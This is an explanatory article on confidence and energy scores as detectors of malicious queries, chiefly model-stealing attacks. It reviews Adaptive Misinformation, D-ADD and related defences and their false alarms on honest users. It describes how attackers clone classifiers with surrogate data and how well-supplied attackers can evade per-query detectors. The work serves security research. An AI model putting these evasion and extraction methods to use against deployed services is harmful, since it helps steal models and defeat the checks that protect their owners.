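# Confidence and energy scores as detectors of malicious queries, and their false alarms

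## How confidence and energy scores work, and how their errors are counted

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. A classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object will return one of those ten for any image, including an eleventh kind of object, a page of text or random static. An OOD score reflects how unfamiliar an input is, and a system can refuse inputs whose scores cross a threshold or send them to a person. The confidence score and the energy score are among the simplest because they need only the classifier's ordinary output.

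Researchers built both scores to make models more reliable, but some defences use them to detect hostile users, treating an unfamiliar query as a sign of one. A query is a single input that a user sends to a deployed model, such as an image or a prompt. Some of these defences try to detect model stealing, in which an attacker sends queries to somebody else's model and trains a copy, the clone, on the answers. The attacker usually lacks the original training data and sends surrogate data from another source. For this reason, *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) treats low confidence as a sign of theft, and *D-ADD* (2025) includes both low confidence and high energy among the detectors it compares. Other defences try to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to make a language model give output its developers trained it to refuse. In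 these settings, a query is malicious if its sender wants to copy the model or obtain harmful output, and benign if the sender wants to use the service as intended, even if the photograph is blurred or the prompt is clumsy.

### Logits, softmax and the confidence score

A classifier with K classes ends in K real numbers, the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x), one for each class. A larger logit counts in favour of its class, but logits are not probabilities: they can be negative and they have no fixed total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

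p(k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

A language model ends the same way, with one logit for each word or word fragment that could come next.

The confidence score is the largest of the K probabilities, usually called the maximum softmax probability (MSP) in the OOD literature. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* to predict whether a classifier has got a particular example wrong and whether the example comes from a different distribution than the training data. They were worried about classifiers that fail without warning, such as a medical diagnosis model that classifies a difficult case with high confidence instead of flagging it for a doctor. They did not consider hostile users in this paper, and they dealt with adversarial images in a separate one.

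They claimed only that confidence tends to be lower on misclassified and OOD inputs than on inputs the classifier gets right, not that the score is a trustworthy probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. A threshold can often separate the groups even when the score is misleading as a probability. But because the same score is used to detect both misclassified and OOD inputs, a low value cannot show whether the input is foreign to the training data or a hard example of a familiar class.

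### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, had the same goal of safe deployment but objected to the softmax, because neural networks can produce arbitrarily high confidence on inputs far from the training data. Their replacement works on the logits directly:

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

The temperature T is a positive constant. Liu and colleagues tried values up to 1,000, found that larger ones made familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell apart, and recommended T = 1. At that setting, the energy is roughly the largest logit with its sign reversed, because the largest logit dominates the sum. Inputs with low energy (a large negative number) count as familiar, and those with high energy count as OOD. Sign conventions differ between papers. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022), for example,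 calls −E(x) the "energy score", so a high value there means a familiar input.

An invented classifier with three classes, at T = 1, shows how the two scores differ.

| Logits | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | −10.00 |
| (4, 2, 1) | 0.844 | −4.17 |
| (10, 8, 7) | 0.844 | −10.17 |

Adding 6 to each of the logits (4, 2, 1) gives (10, 8, 7). Confidence stays at 0.844 because the numerator and denominator of the softmax both grow by a factor of e⁶. Energy falls by 6, so it reflects the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards.

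The scores can also disagree about which of two inputs is the stranger. Going from (10, 2, 1) to (10, 8, 7) leaves the top logit alone and brings its rivals closer. Confidence drops, which makes the input look less familiar, while energy drops slightly too, which makes it look more familiar. Some algebra shows why. Write m(x) for the largest logit and r(x) = log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x) − m(x)) for the contribution of the rivals; r(x) is close to zero when the top class has no serious rival and rises to log K when all the logits are equal. At T = 1,

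−E(x) = m(x) + r(x), and log confidence = −r(x).

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) points out that the logits of the rival classes enter the two scores with opposite signs. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which the level of the logits helps tell two images apart. Their classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes), gave a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

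### Is energy a measure of how rare an input is?

The theoretical case for energy rests on probability density. A natural definition of an unfamiliar input is one to which the training distribution gives a low density p(x), but a classifier estimates only the probability of a class given an input and has no output for p(x). Liu and colleagues took a construction from energy-based models, in which any suitable energy function defines a density:

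p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z

Z is the integral of the numerator over all possible inputs. It is intractable to compute for images, but it is the same for every input. Since log p(x) = −E(x)/T − log Z, ranking inputs by energy ranks them by this density without computing Z. Ranking by confidence does not, because at T = 1 the logarithm of confidence is E(x) + m(x), which equals −log p(x) + m(x) − log Z, and m(x) changes from one input to the next. Liu and colleagues conclude that energy is a sound score and that confidence is biased.

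The derivation is correct for a finite Z and a fixed network, but its density is the one defined by the network's own logits, which nobody fitted to the data. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, depends on the logits only through the softmax, which doesn't change when the same constant is added to all of them. Adding a different constant for each input could therefore put the energies in any order without changing the predictions or the loss. As a result, minimizing the loss doesn't require the network's implied density to follow the true one. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis that restates the argument, explicitly refers to the marginal density "of the model".

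Energy looks better supported as a useful statistic of the logits than as an estimate of how rare an input is. The evidence comes from JEM, a classifier trained to model the density of its inputs. JEM's log-density has the same form as the energy score, up to a constant, yet it detected OOD inputs much less well. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) reports a comparison with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. JEM's density scored 0.67, JEM's confidence 0.89, and the energy of an ordinary classifier 0.91. A reviewer asked about JEM in NeurIPS's published reviews, accepted the reply, and raised the paper's mark. Still, if energy worked because it was close to the true density, one would expect it to work best in the model that had learned a density.

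### Thresholds and the two meanings of FPR95

A score becomes a detector once someone chooses a threshold for flagging queries. The detection rate is the share of malicious queries that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign queries that it flags. A stricter threshold flags more queries, so it raises both rates. Suppose a hypothetical detector gives 100 benign and 100 malicious queries the following suspicion scores.

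| Suspicion score | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign queries | 80 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Malicious queries | 5 | 40 | 0 | 55 | 0 |

Flagging every query that scores 8 or above gives a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 55%. Lowering the threshold to 4 raises the false-alarm rate to 20% and the detection rate to 95%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all possible thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, and the area under it equals the probability that a random malicious query gets a more suspicious score than a random benign one, with ties counting half. The invented detector has an AUROC of 0.86. Hendrycks and Gimpel chose this measure because it doesn't require picking a threshold, and they note that it stays the same whichever class is called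 positive. An operator still has to run the detector at one threshold, where it can perform poorly despite a respectable AUROC. AUROC also depends heavily on the test data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) warns that it doesn't separate the quality of a score from the effect of the particular kind of shift in the test.

The other common figure is FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which class is called positive. Most OOD papers call in-distribution inputs positive, as Liu and colleagues and the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) do. FPR95 is then the fraction of OOD images that the detector accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of in-distribution ones, as Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. Security papers usually call attacks positive, so FPR95 is the fraction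 of honest queries that the detector flags by mistake at the threshold where it catches 95% of attacks.

The invented detector's FPR95 is 45% under the OOD convention (at a threshold of 8, it misses 45 of the 100 malicious queries) and 20% under the security convention (at a threshold of 4, it flags 20 of the 100 benign ones). Not all OOD papers use the OOD convention. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to the benchmark just named, treats OOD inputs as positive, for example. Converting from one convention to the other requires the full curve. An FPR95 of 33% under the OOD convention can still be read as a detection rate of 67% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, if benign queries resemble the training data and malicious ones resemble the OOD test set.

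None of these measures includes the base rate, the share of all queries that are malicious. If π is the base rate, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged queries that really are malicious is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

With equal numbers of benign and malicious queries and a threshold of 8, 92% of the flags are correct. If the same detector handles 10,000 queries of which 100 are malicious, it catches 55 of the malicious ones and flags 495 benign ones, so nine flags in ten are wrong. At a threshold of 4 it catches 95 and flags 1,980 benign queries, and fewer than one flag in twenty is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel recognized this problem and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the base rate, but OOD examples made up a large share of their test mixtures. When they tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against photographs of scenes, two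 thirds of the images were OOD. Malicious queries would be a much smaller share of the traffic to a public service with mostly honest users.

### How well the scores separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs

In those early tests, confidence detected some kinds of unfamiliar input well and others poorly. Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUROC of 95% for separating CIFAR-10 from the scene photographs and 85% for separating handwritten digits from printed letters. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 80% against tweets but only 61% against weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire. They also added airport, car and street noise to speech recordings. Confidence separated the noisy recordings from the clean ones with an AUROC of 98 to 100%, although a human listener could still hear the speakers clearly. This was a success as OOD detection, but a security filter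 should not flag a customer who calls a transcription service from an airport.

Liu and colleagues compared energy with confidence on a WideResNet, a common type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Averaged over six sets of unfamiliar (OOD) images, FPR95 was 51.04% with confidence and 33.01% with energy. Average AUROC rose by less than one point, from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell on two of the six sets, textures and house numbers. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, energy lowered FPR95 by about 7 points, but the detector still accepted 73.60% of the OOD images. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on a large collection of outlier images to raise the energy of those images. This reduced FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.32%, but it requires retraining the model and having suitable outliers.

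The large advantage did not hold generally. Zhang and colleagues tested both scores on four benchmarks with ResNet classifiers. They split the unfamiliar images into near-OOD sets, which are hard to tell from the familiar data, and far-OOD sets, which are easier. The figures are AUROC in per cent.

| Familiar data | Near-OOD: confidence | Near-OOD: energy | Far-OOD: confidence | Far-OOD: energy |
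|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 87.58 | 90.73 | 91.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 80.91 | 77.76 | 79.77 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 82.50 | 90.13 | 90.86 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02 | 75.89 | 85.23 | 89.47 |

Energy does better than confidence on all the far-OOD sets, but the margin is clear only on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Confidence does better in three of four cases on the near-OOD sets, always by less than a point. Zhang and colleagues tested roughly 40 methods, and none was consistently the best.

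Later comparisons show that which score does better also depends on the network. *Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* reports that energy had the lowest FPR95 on MobileNetV3, a compact network on which confidence did much worse, while for ResNet-50d the rivals' term worked better with the sign it has in the confidence score. The widest gaps appear in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), which tests zero-shot classifiers, which match images to class names without training on those classes. Average FPR95 over its 13 test domains is 48.1% for confidence and 58.8% for energy. On ImageNet-1K, energy accepts 97.2% of the unfamiliar images and its AUROC is 37.0%, so it would have done better with its ranking reversed. On handwritten digits, energy has an FPR95 of 3.2%, against 48.5% for confidence. Energy responds to the overall level of the logits, which may plausibly reflect familiarity in some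 models and domains and something else in others.

The newest of these comparisons, by Rozumnyi and colleagues, uses a hard test set of 655 pictures from ImageNet's own validation set that, on careful inspection, belong to none of the 1,000 classes. They ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers. Neither plain confidence nor plain energy was the best detector for any of the eight, by FPR95 or by AUROC. Mahalanobis-type scores, which measure how far a network's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training images, had the lowest FPR95 on most of the classifiers. But the best detector's lead over the second best was small, 2.1 points on one classifier and 2.8 on another, and the lowest FPR95 that any supervised classifier reached was 64.4%. The choice of test images mattered far more than the choice of score. With a single classifier and the best detector for each test set,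 FPR95 ranged from 1.2% on photographs of plants to 65.0% on the 655 pictures.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a better formula won't fix the errors of scores that use the logits, because these scores measure how unsure a classifier is about which label to give, not whether the input comes from another distribution. A classifier that has learned only cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane has features that separate cats from dogs. *CORE* (2026) finds logit-based scores the most consistent family across network types, but acknowledges that they miss unfamiliar inputs that yield confident logits. They can also flag an ordinary input that is ambiguous between two familiar classes. A detector of malicious queries that relies on these scores can therefore miss hostile queries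 that the model classifies confidently and flag harmless ones that it classifies with low confidence.

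## Adaptive Misinformation: withholding correct answers from unfamiliar queries

The case for treating unfamiliar queries as malicious is strongest in model stealing, where the attacker's situation gives a reason to expect strange queries. Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi made this case in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020. Their defence, Adaptive Misinformation, returns the model's real predictions for familiar queries and false ones for unfamiliar queries.

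### Why a thief's queries should look unfamiliar

Companies often sell access to valuable classifiers they have trained but keep the parameters and training data private. An attacker can query such a classifier and use the probabilities it returns as labels to train a clone. Knowledge distillation uses the same principle to train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The attacker could use the clone to run a competing service. Kariyappa and Qureshi also warn that the clone can help an attacker construct inputs that the original misclassifies, and that it can leak information about the private training data.

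Adaptive Misinformation assumes a data-limited attacker, because somebody with a large labelled dataset from the model's own domain could train on it instead. The attacker therefore has to find other inputs, which can be surrogate or synthetic. In the paper's example of surrogate data, an attacker who wants to copy a classifier of dog breeds sends it pictures of cats. Attackers make synthetic data by altering a small number of genuine examples.

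Surrogate data works surprisingly well for cloning a model. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) reproduced Knockoff Nets, an attack that uses ordinary photographs as queries, with 100,000 images from ImageNet. Their clone of a traffic-sign classifier reached 94.8% accuracy, against 98.1% for the original, although ImageNet and the classifier have no labels in common. Across five victim models, the clones kept 75% to 97% of the original's accuracy.

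If attackers lack the training data, their queries should be out of distribution (OOD), and the model's confidence might reveal this. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested this with a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Held-out CIFAR-10 images, which stood in for honest users' queries, mostly received high confidence, while surrogate images from CIFAR-100 and synthetic images both tended to receive lower confidence. They conclude that all existing attacks "invariably" produce OOD queries, a broad claim to base on two representative attacks.

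### The detector, the false answers and the switch

The detector is a threshold τ on the confidence score, written y_max here. A query counts as familiar when y_max > τ and as OOD otherwise. Kariyappa and Qureshi don't rely on the confidence of an ordinary classifier, however. They train theirs with outlier exposure, an existing technique that shows the classifier a second dataset of irrelevant images and teaches it to be unsure about them. The training objective is

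E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D_in [L(f(x), y)] + λ · Eₓ′∼D_out [L(f(x′), U)]

The first term is the usual loss on the real training data D_in. In the second, x′ comes from the outlier dataset D_out, and the target U is the uniform distribution, which gives each class a probability of 10% when there are ten. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term. The defender used ImageNet photographs as outliers for the CIFAR-10 model and indoor scenes for a model that classifies 17 kinds of flower. The simulated attackers used different datasets (CIFAR-100 against the CIFAR-10 model and ImageNet against the flower model), so the defender did not train on the attacker's images.

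Outlier exposure trains the model to give low confidence to at least some unfamiliar images, which partly addresses the objection that confidence measures only uncertainty about the label. But a genuine flower photograph that could show either of two species can still get low confidence, and the detector then treats it like an indoor scene.

The false answers come from a second network, the misinformation model f̂. It learns from the same labelled training data as the real model, but with a loss that rewards it for avoiding the right class:

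loss = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D_in [−log(1 − f̂(x, y))]

Here f̂(x, y) is the probability that the misinformation model assigns to the correct class y. The loss is about 2.30 when this probability is 0.9, about 0.11 when it is 0.1, and zero when it is 0.

A blend of the two networks' outputs goes back to the user:

y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x), where α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν(y_max − τ)))

The user gets the genuine answer when confidence is well above the threshold (α close to 0) and the false one when it is well below (α close to 1). The constant ν controls how abruptly the output changes between them. Kariyappa and Qureshi describe a gradual switch, but they set ν to 1,000, which makes it very steep. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.90. The answer is then 99.3% genuine for a photograph with a confidence of 0.905 and 99.3% false for one with a confidence of 0.895. Slightly worse lighting could move an honest user's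 photograph below the threshold.

Raising the threshold τ sends false answers to more attackers and more honest users. Kariyappa and Qureshi write that lowering τ catches more attacks, but under their formula τ has to be raised. They treat the choice of τ as a constrained optimization problem, in which the defender minimizes the clone's accuracy while keeping the service's own accuracy above a level T. Both accuracies are averages over data from the defender's problem domain, so the constraint doesn't cover users whose inputs come from outside it.

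### How much the clones suffered

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defence on four image tasks: handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and Flowers-17. They gave the surrogate-data attacker 50,000 queries and the same network architecture as the victim, which favours the attacker. They report that the defence lowered clone accuracy by up to 40% while reducing accuracy for benign users by less than 0.5%.

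The paper compares Adaptive Misinformation with Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defence that also returns a blend, (1 − α) · f(x) + α · η. Prediction Poisoning chooses the distribution η to push the clone's training in the wrong direction, and its α doesn't depend on how suspicious the query looks, so every user gets a distorted answer. On Flowers-17, with the service's accuracy at about 91% under either defence, the clone reached 63.6% accuracy under Prediction Poisoning and 14.3% under Adaptive Misinformation. Random guessing among the 17 classes would give about 6%.

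The 14.3% clone accuracy and the accuracy loss of under 0.5% come from different settings. In the setting that held the clone to 14.3%, the defence lowered the flower model's accuracy for honest users by about seven percentage points from 98.2%, so at least 7% of the test images must have gone from a right answer to a wrong one. An operator who wants to keep the loss below half a point can't count on the clone being that inaccurate.

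Kariyappa and Qureshi give two reasons for Adaptive Misinformation's advantage over Prediction Poisoning. The first is that Adaptive Misinformation is selective, whereas increasing the distortion in Prediction Poisoning eventually changes the top class for everybody, and the service's accuracy falls to zero. The second is that Prediction Poisoning's distorted answers still resemble the true ones. Clones of the digit and flower models stayed close to 50% accuracy even when the service had become useless to honest customers. The misinformation model's answers were further from the true ones in Hellinger distance (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions), so the attacker learned less from them.

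The advantage was much smaller against the synthetic-data attack. Those clones were less accurate to begin with, and when the attacker trained on only the top class of each answer, Adaptive Misinformation was comparable to Prediction Poisoning or slightly better. Adaptive Misinformation needs less than twice the computation of an unprotected model, while Prediction Poisoning must compute several gradients for each query.

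A simpler option returns only the name of the top class and withholds the probabilities, so it never gives an honest user a false answer. Kariyappa and Qureshi found little benefit from a related defence that distorts the probabilities but preserves the top class. Atli and colleagues found that returning only the class cut a clone's accuracy from 54.8% to 18.0% for a classifier of 200 bird species and from 71.1% to 53.6% for CIFAR-10, but only from 92.4% to 91.6% for traffic signs. They attribute much of this variation to the number of classes, because a single class name leaves out more information when there are many classes.

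### Who counted as a benign user

These experiments use the model's own test set to represent benign users. Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so they share its sources, resolution and framing. The small loss of accuracy therefore shows that the defence rarely harms users whose inputs closely resemble the training data. The experiments do not measure the false-alarm rate for someone with a cheap camera, a scanned print or an unusual flower. A later test in 2025 used benign queries that differ from the training set.

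Even for the test set, the loss of accuracy can understate the number of false alarms. The CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of its test images correctly, so it is wrong on 640 of the 10,000. Wrong answers tend to have low confidence, which makes these images especially likely to fall below the threshold. In principle, the detector could flag all 640, a false-alarm rate of 6.4%, without reducing measured accuracy, because it would only replace one wrong answer with another. Users would still lose information, because the original answer might have ranked the right class second, and its low confidence would have given them a reason to be careful.

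Under Kariyappa and Qureshi's rule, if a query is out-of-distribution (OOD), "the user is considered to be malicious". The argument that attackers have limited data supports the converse, that malicious users are likely to send unfamiliar queries. If theft is rare, most unfamiliar images may still come from honest customers.

A false alarm is also more harmful here than in a system that refuses unfamiliar inputs or sends them to a person. Adaptive Misinformation returns an ordinary-looking list of probabilities from a network trained to be wrong. Nothing indicates that the answer is false, so the user doesn't know to appeal, send a better photograph or look for another source.

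An attacker might use the confidence of the returned answers to guess which ones are genuine. Kariyappa and Qureshi respond that the operator can smooth the true answers or sharpen the false ones until their confidence levels look alike. This makes false alarms worse for honest users, who would then receive a wrong answer with normal-looking confidence. Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge that defences of this type are unsuitable wherever users rely on the confidence of predictions in later processing. The false answers themselves can also rule the approach out. Atli and colleagues, discussing a different defence that occasionally returns wrong predictions, note that this may be unacceptable in an application such as malware detection.

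### How often surrogate queries stand out

Atli and colleagues directly tested the claim that a detector can recognize surrogate queries. They sent ImageNet photographs to five victim models and measured how many of the photographs each of several detectors caught. One detector was the plain confidence score, without outlier exposure. Another was their own filter, a separate classifier that they trained to distinguish the victim's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. They too used test images as the benign queries.

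| Victim model's task | Confidence: detection rate at 5% false alarms | Trained filter: detection rate | Trained filter: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object (Caltech) | 13% | 63% | 44% |
| 200 bird species | 39% | 93% | 7% |
| Retinal disease | 5% | 99% | 1% |
| Traffic signs | 77% | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 96% | 4% |

Plain confidence missed two thirds of the attack queries on CIFAR-10, and for the retinal model it did no better than flagging images at random. The retinal classifier apparently labelled photographs of dogs and cars as confidently as real scans. The trained filter did far better on four of the five tasks, and its results barely changed when the attacker switched to photographs from OpenImages, which does not overlap with ImageNet. The plain confidence score therefore misses most of the detectable difference between surrogate and genuine queries.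 Much of Adaptive Misinformation's success probably comes from outlier exposure, which, like the filter, learns from examples of foreign images.

The object classifier is a harder case because better training didn't solve the problem. About 42% of its classes also appear in ImageNet, so many of the attacker's photographs show things the model was built to recognize. No detector in the comparison could separate the attacker's queries from legitimate ones at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Atli and colleagues conclude that detection is better suited to services with a narrow task, such as reading traffic signs, than to general-purpose classifiers.

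### Attackers with better data

The discussion so far assumes an attacker who doesn't have, or doesn't look for, suitable data, which Atli and colleagues consider unrealistic. A service usually advertises what it does, and anyone can collect relevant images from public datasets, search engines or data vendors. If the attacker's images come from roughly the same distribution as the training data, a detector of unfamiliar inputs can do no better than chance. They argue this rather than measure it, but it follows almost directly from the definition of OOD detection. They recommend more work on watermarks and fingerprints, which help an owner recognize a model after it has been stolen.

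The premise may also be weakening. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, call it "increasingly unreliable" because developers now train large models on vast and varied public data, and attackers may have similarly broad data. They replace the original model, for every user, with one trained to agree with it on benign data while being hard to imitate. Because this defense doesn't try to identify malicious queries, it can't single out an honest user by mistake, but any loss of quality affects all users.

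Looking for patterns across many queries may not catch a well-supplied attacker either. Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) studies "observational" defences, which try to detect model stealing by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches malicious clients and stops them from reconstructing the model. Karchmer proves that, for models that a decision tree of moderate (polynomial) size can compute, no efficient observational defence with a basic form of completeness can also be sound, unless a standard cryptographic assumption is false.

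The assumption concerns the Learning Parity with Noise problem. Someone has a secret string of bits and reveals, for many random selections of its positions, whether the number of ones is odd or even, with some of the answers deliberately wrong. Recovering the secret would be easy if every answer were right, but the errors appear to make it extremely hard. Karchmer uses this hardness to show that some attacks get past any defence of the kind described. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't imply that every real attacker can escape detection, and it covers decision trees, not deep image classifiers specifically. It matters for false alarms because a defender who insists on soundness must give up completeness, and so must obstruct some benign clients.

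### Does a well-supplied attacker need to steal?

Defenders can reply that the attackers who escape detection have the least to gain. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving simulated attackers different shares of a victim's real training images. With half of the CIFAR-10 training set, the attacker's clone reached 92.09% accuracy, compared with 95.54% for the victim. But training on the victim's answers gave almost the same accuracy as training on the true labels, and the clone didn't learn any faster. The victim had supplied only labels, and the paper estimates that commercial services would label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images for $2,000 to $2,400.

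Surrogate queries helped most when attackers had little genuine data. They improved the result by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but by no more than 1.4% for one with half of it. Shafran and colleagues also built a hybrid model that, much like Adaptive Misinformation, gives misleading answers when its confidence falls below a threshold. Against attackers who depended on surrogate queries, it reduced clone accuracy to near what they could have achieved with their own data alone, and sometimes lower. The effect was weaker in some tests on a language task, where the surrogate sentences resembled the real data.

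This is a good defence of the data-limited premise as a description of who benefits from stealing. A detector that stops only attackers with little data may still stop many of those who would profit from the theft. But the calculation compares the cost of stealing a classifier with the cost of training one, so it doesn't cover an attacker who wants the clone to fool the original or extract private information. It also depends on cheap labels. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge medical data as an exception, because querying the victim may be the cheapest way to get expert labels. An attacker who already has unlabelled retinal scans would have a good reason to copy a diagnostic model, and the detector could fail to distinguish those scans from a clinic's.

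## The 2025 test with benign users whose data differ from the training set

The tests described so far used a model's own test images as honest users' queries. *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also used images from other datasets. The paper introduces the D-ADD defence and compares how well confidence and energy detect queries sent to clone an image classifier.

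Mei and colleagues object to detectors that judge each query alone. Some legitimate queries differ more from the training data than attack queries do, so these detectors raise "false-alarms for those low-quality benign queries". Moving the threshold can't solve this when an honest customer's picture gets a more suspicious score than a thief's, because any threshold that flags the thief's picture also flags the customer's.

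Mei and colleagues accept that thieves lack the original training data, but point out that honest users lack it too, so queries from either group can look unfamiliar. This weakens the case for treating unfamiliar queries as hostile. They therefore assume only that benign queries are "overall" closer in meaning to the training data than malicious ones. Individual queries can still be exceptions, and a per-query detector misclassifies those.

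### The simulated thieves and customers

The experiment used five classifiers, each trained on a different dataset: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Flower-17. The simulated thief sent each classifier surrogate data from another dataset. The MNIST and FashionMNIST classifiers received images from each other's datasets, as did the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers, and the Flower-17 classifier received indoor scenes.

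In the first scenario, the benign queries came from the classifier's own test set, a common choice that Mei and colleagues call possibly "overly idealized". In the second, they came from a different collection showing the same things. The MNIST classifier received handwritten digits from USPS, and the CIFAR-10 classifier received photographs from STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Mei and colleagues removed the tenth, monkeys. They also made smaller benign sets with only seven or three randomly chosen classes, since a real customer may care about only a few of the things a classifier can recognize. They ran the second scenario on only two of the five classifiers because they found suitable benign images only for those.

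In this design, the honest user's data have covariate shift and the thief's have semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but still belong to classes the model knows. Under semantic shift, they belong to classes it was never trained on. For the MNIST classifier, the honest user's USPS images also show digits, but they are noisier and measure 16 × 16 pixels instead of 28 × 28. The thief's images show clothing, but they share MNIST's size and greyscale format. The CIFAR-10 test has the same structure. The thief's CIFAR-100 images are colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, like the training data, while the honest user's STL-10 photographs measure 96 × 96.

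"Low-quality" is a misleading name for the second group of benign queries. It suits the USPS digits, but the STL-10 photographs differ from the training data without being worse, since they have nine times as many pixels as the CIFAR-10 images.

### How confidence and energy performed

All figures in the table are percentages. A lower FPR95 is better under either definition of the measure.

| Classifier | Benign queries | Malicious queries | FPR95: confidence | FPR95: energy | AUROC: confidence | AUROC: energy |
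|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Own test set | FashionMNIST | 5.26 | 2.16 | 98.65 | 99.53 |
| MNIST | USPS, 10 digits | FashionMNIST | 56.81 | 53.08 | 81.89 | 83.11 |
| MNIST | USPS, 7 digits | FashionMNIST | 56.96 | 53.19 | 81.82 | 83.06 |
| MNIST | USPS, 3 digits | FashionMNIST | 57.58 | 53.66 | 81.55 | 82.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Own test set | CIFAR-100 | 34.46 | 35.47 | 89.14 | 90.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, 9 classes | CIFAR-100 | 57.80 | 58.11 | 77.41 | 80.21 |
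| CIFAR-10 | STL, 7 classes | CIFAR-100 | 58.17 | 58.47 | 77.21 | 80.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, 3 classes | CIFAR-100 | 57.72 | 58.92 | 76.84 | 79.85 |
| FashionMNIST | Own test set | MNIST | 90.56 | 91.78 | 59.90 | 71.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | Own test set | CIFAR-10 | 60.14 | 65.17 | 76.79 | 77.19 |
| Flower-17 | Own test set | Indoor scenes | 51.18 | 63.53 | 84.41 | 87.57 |

The AUROC columns measure the objection directly, because 100% minus AUROC is the chance that a random benign query looks more suspicious than a random malicious one. With energy scores on the MNIST classifier, this happens in about one pair in 200 when the benign queries are MNIST test images and one pair in six when they are USPS digits. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, changing the source of the benign queries raises the rate from about one pair in ten to one in five.

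The change of data source raised the false alarm rate, while limiting the honest user to fewer classes had little effect. Going from ten USPS digits to three, or from nine STL classes to three, changed every figure by less than one percentage point. A per-query detector keeps no record of the user's other queries, so it doesn't penalize a narrow interest unless the chosen classes are hard.

Both scores also did badly in some tests without any such change. The worst result came from the clothing classifier, whose confidence separated its own test images from handwritten digits with an AUROC of only 59.90%, where 50% is chance. With the roles reversed, the MNIST digit classifier told the same two collections apart almost perfectly, so how foreign a query looks depends on the classifier as well as the images. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. The clothing classifier is less accurate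 than the digit classifier (86.08% against 99.21%), but the CIFAR-100 classifier is less accurate still, at 74.53%, and had a much higher AUROC than the clothing classifier.

Energy had the higher AUROC in all eleven rows, but its FPR95 was worse than confidence's in seven of them. Mei and colleagues call the two scores comparable and conclude that both work well only for the simple MNIST model. Their results on unshifted data don't seem to come from unusually poor classifiers, since Liu and colleagues reported a slightly lower AUROC for energy in separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 (87%, compared with 90.45% here).

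### What FPR95 counts here

Mei and colleagues don't say whether FPR95 is the share of attacks missed at 5% false alarms or the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. They count a detection as correct when a query from a benign account is labelled positive or one from a malicious account is labelled negative, which suggests that FPR95 is the share of attacks missed.

That reading would also follow the usual OOD convention, which *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses. The energy score's 58.11% on the nine STL classes would then be the share of the thief's queries that go undetected.

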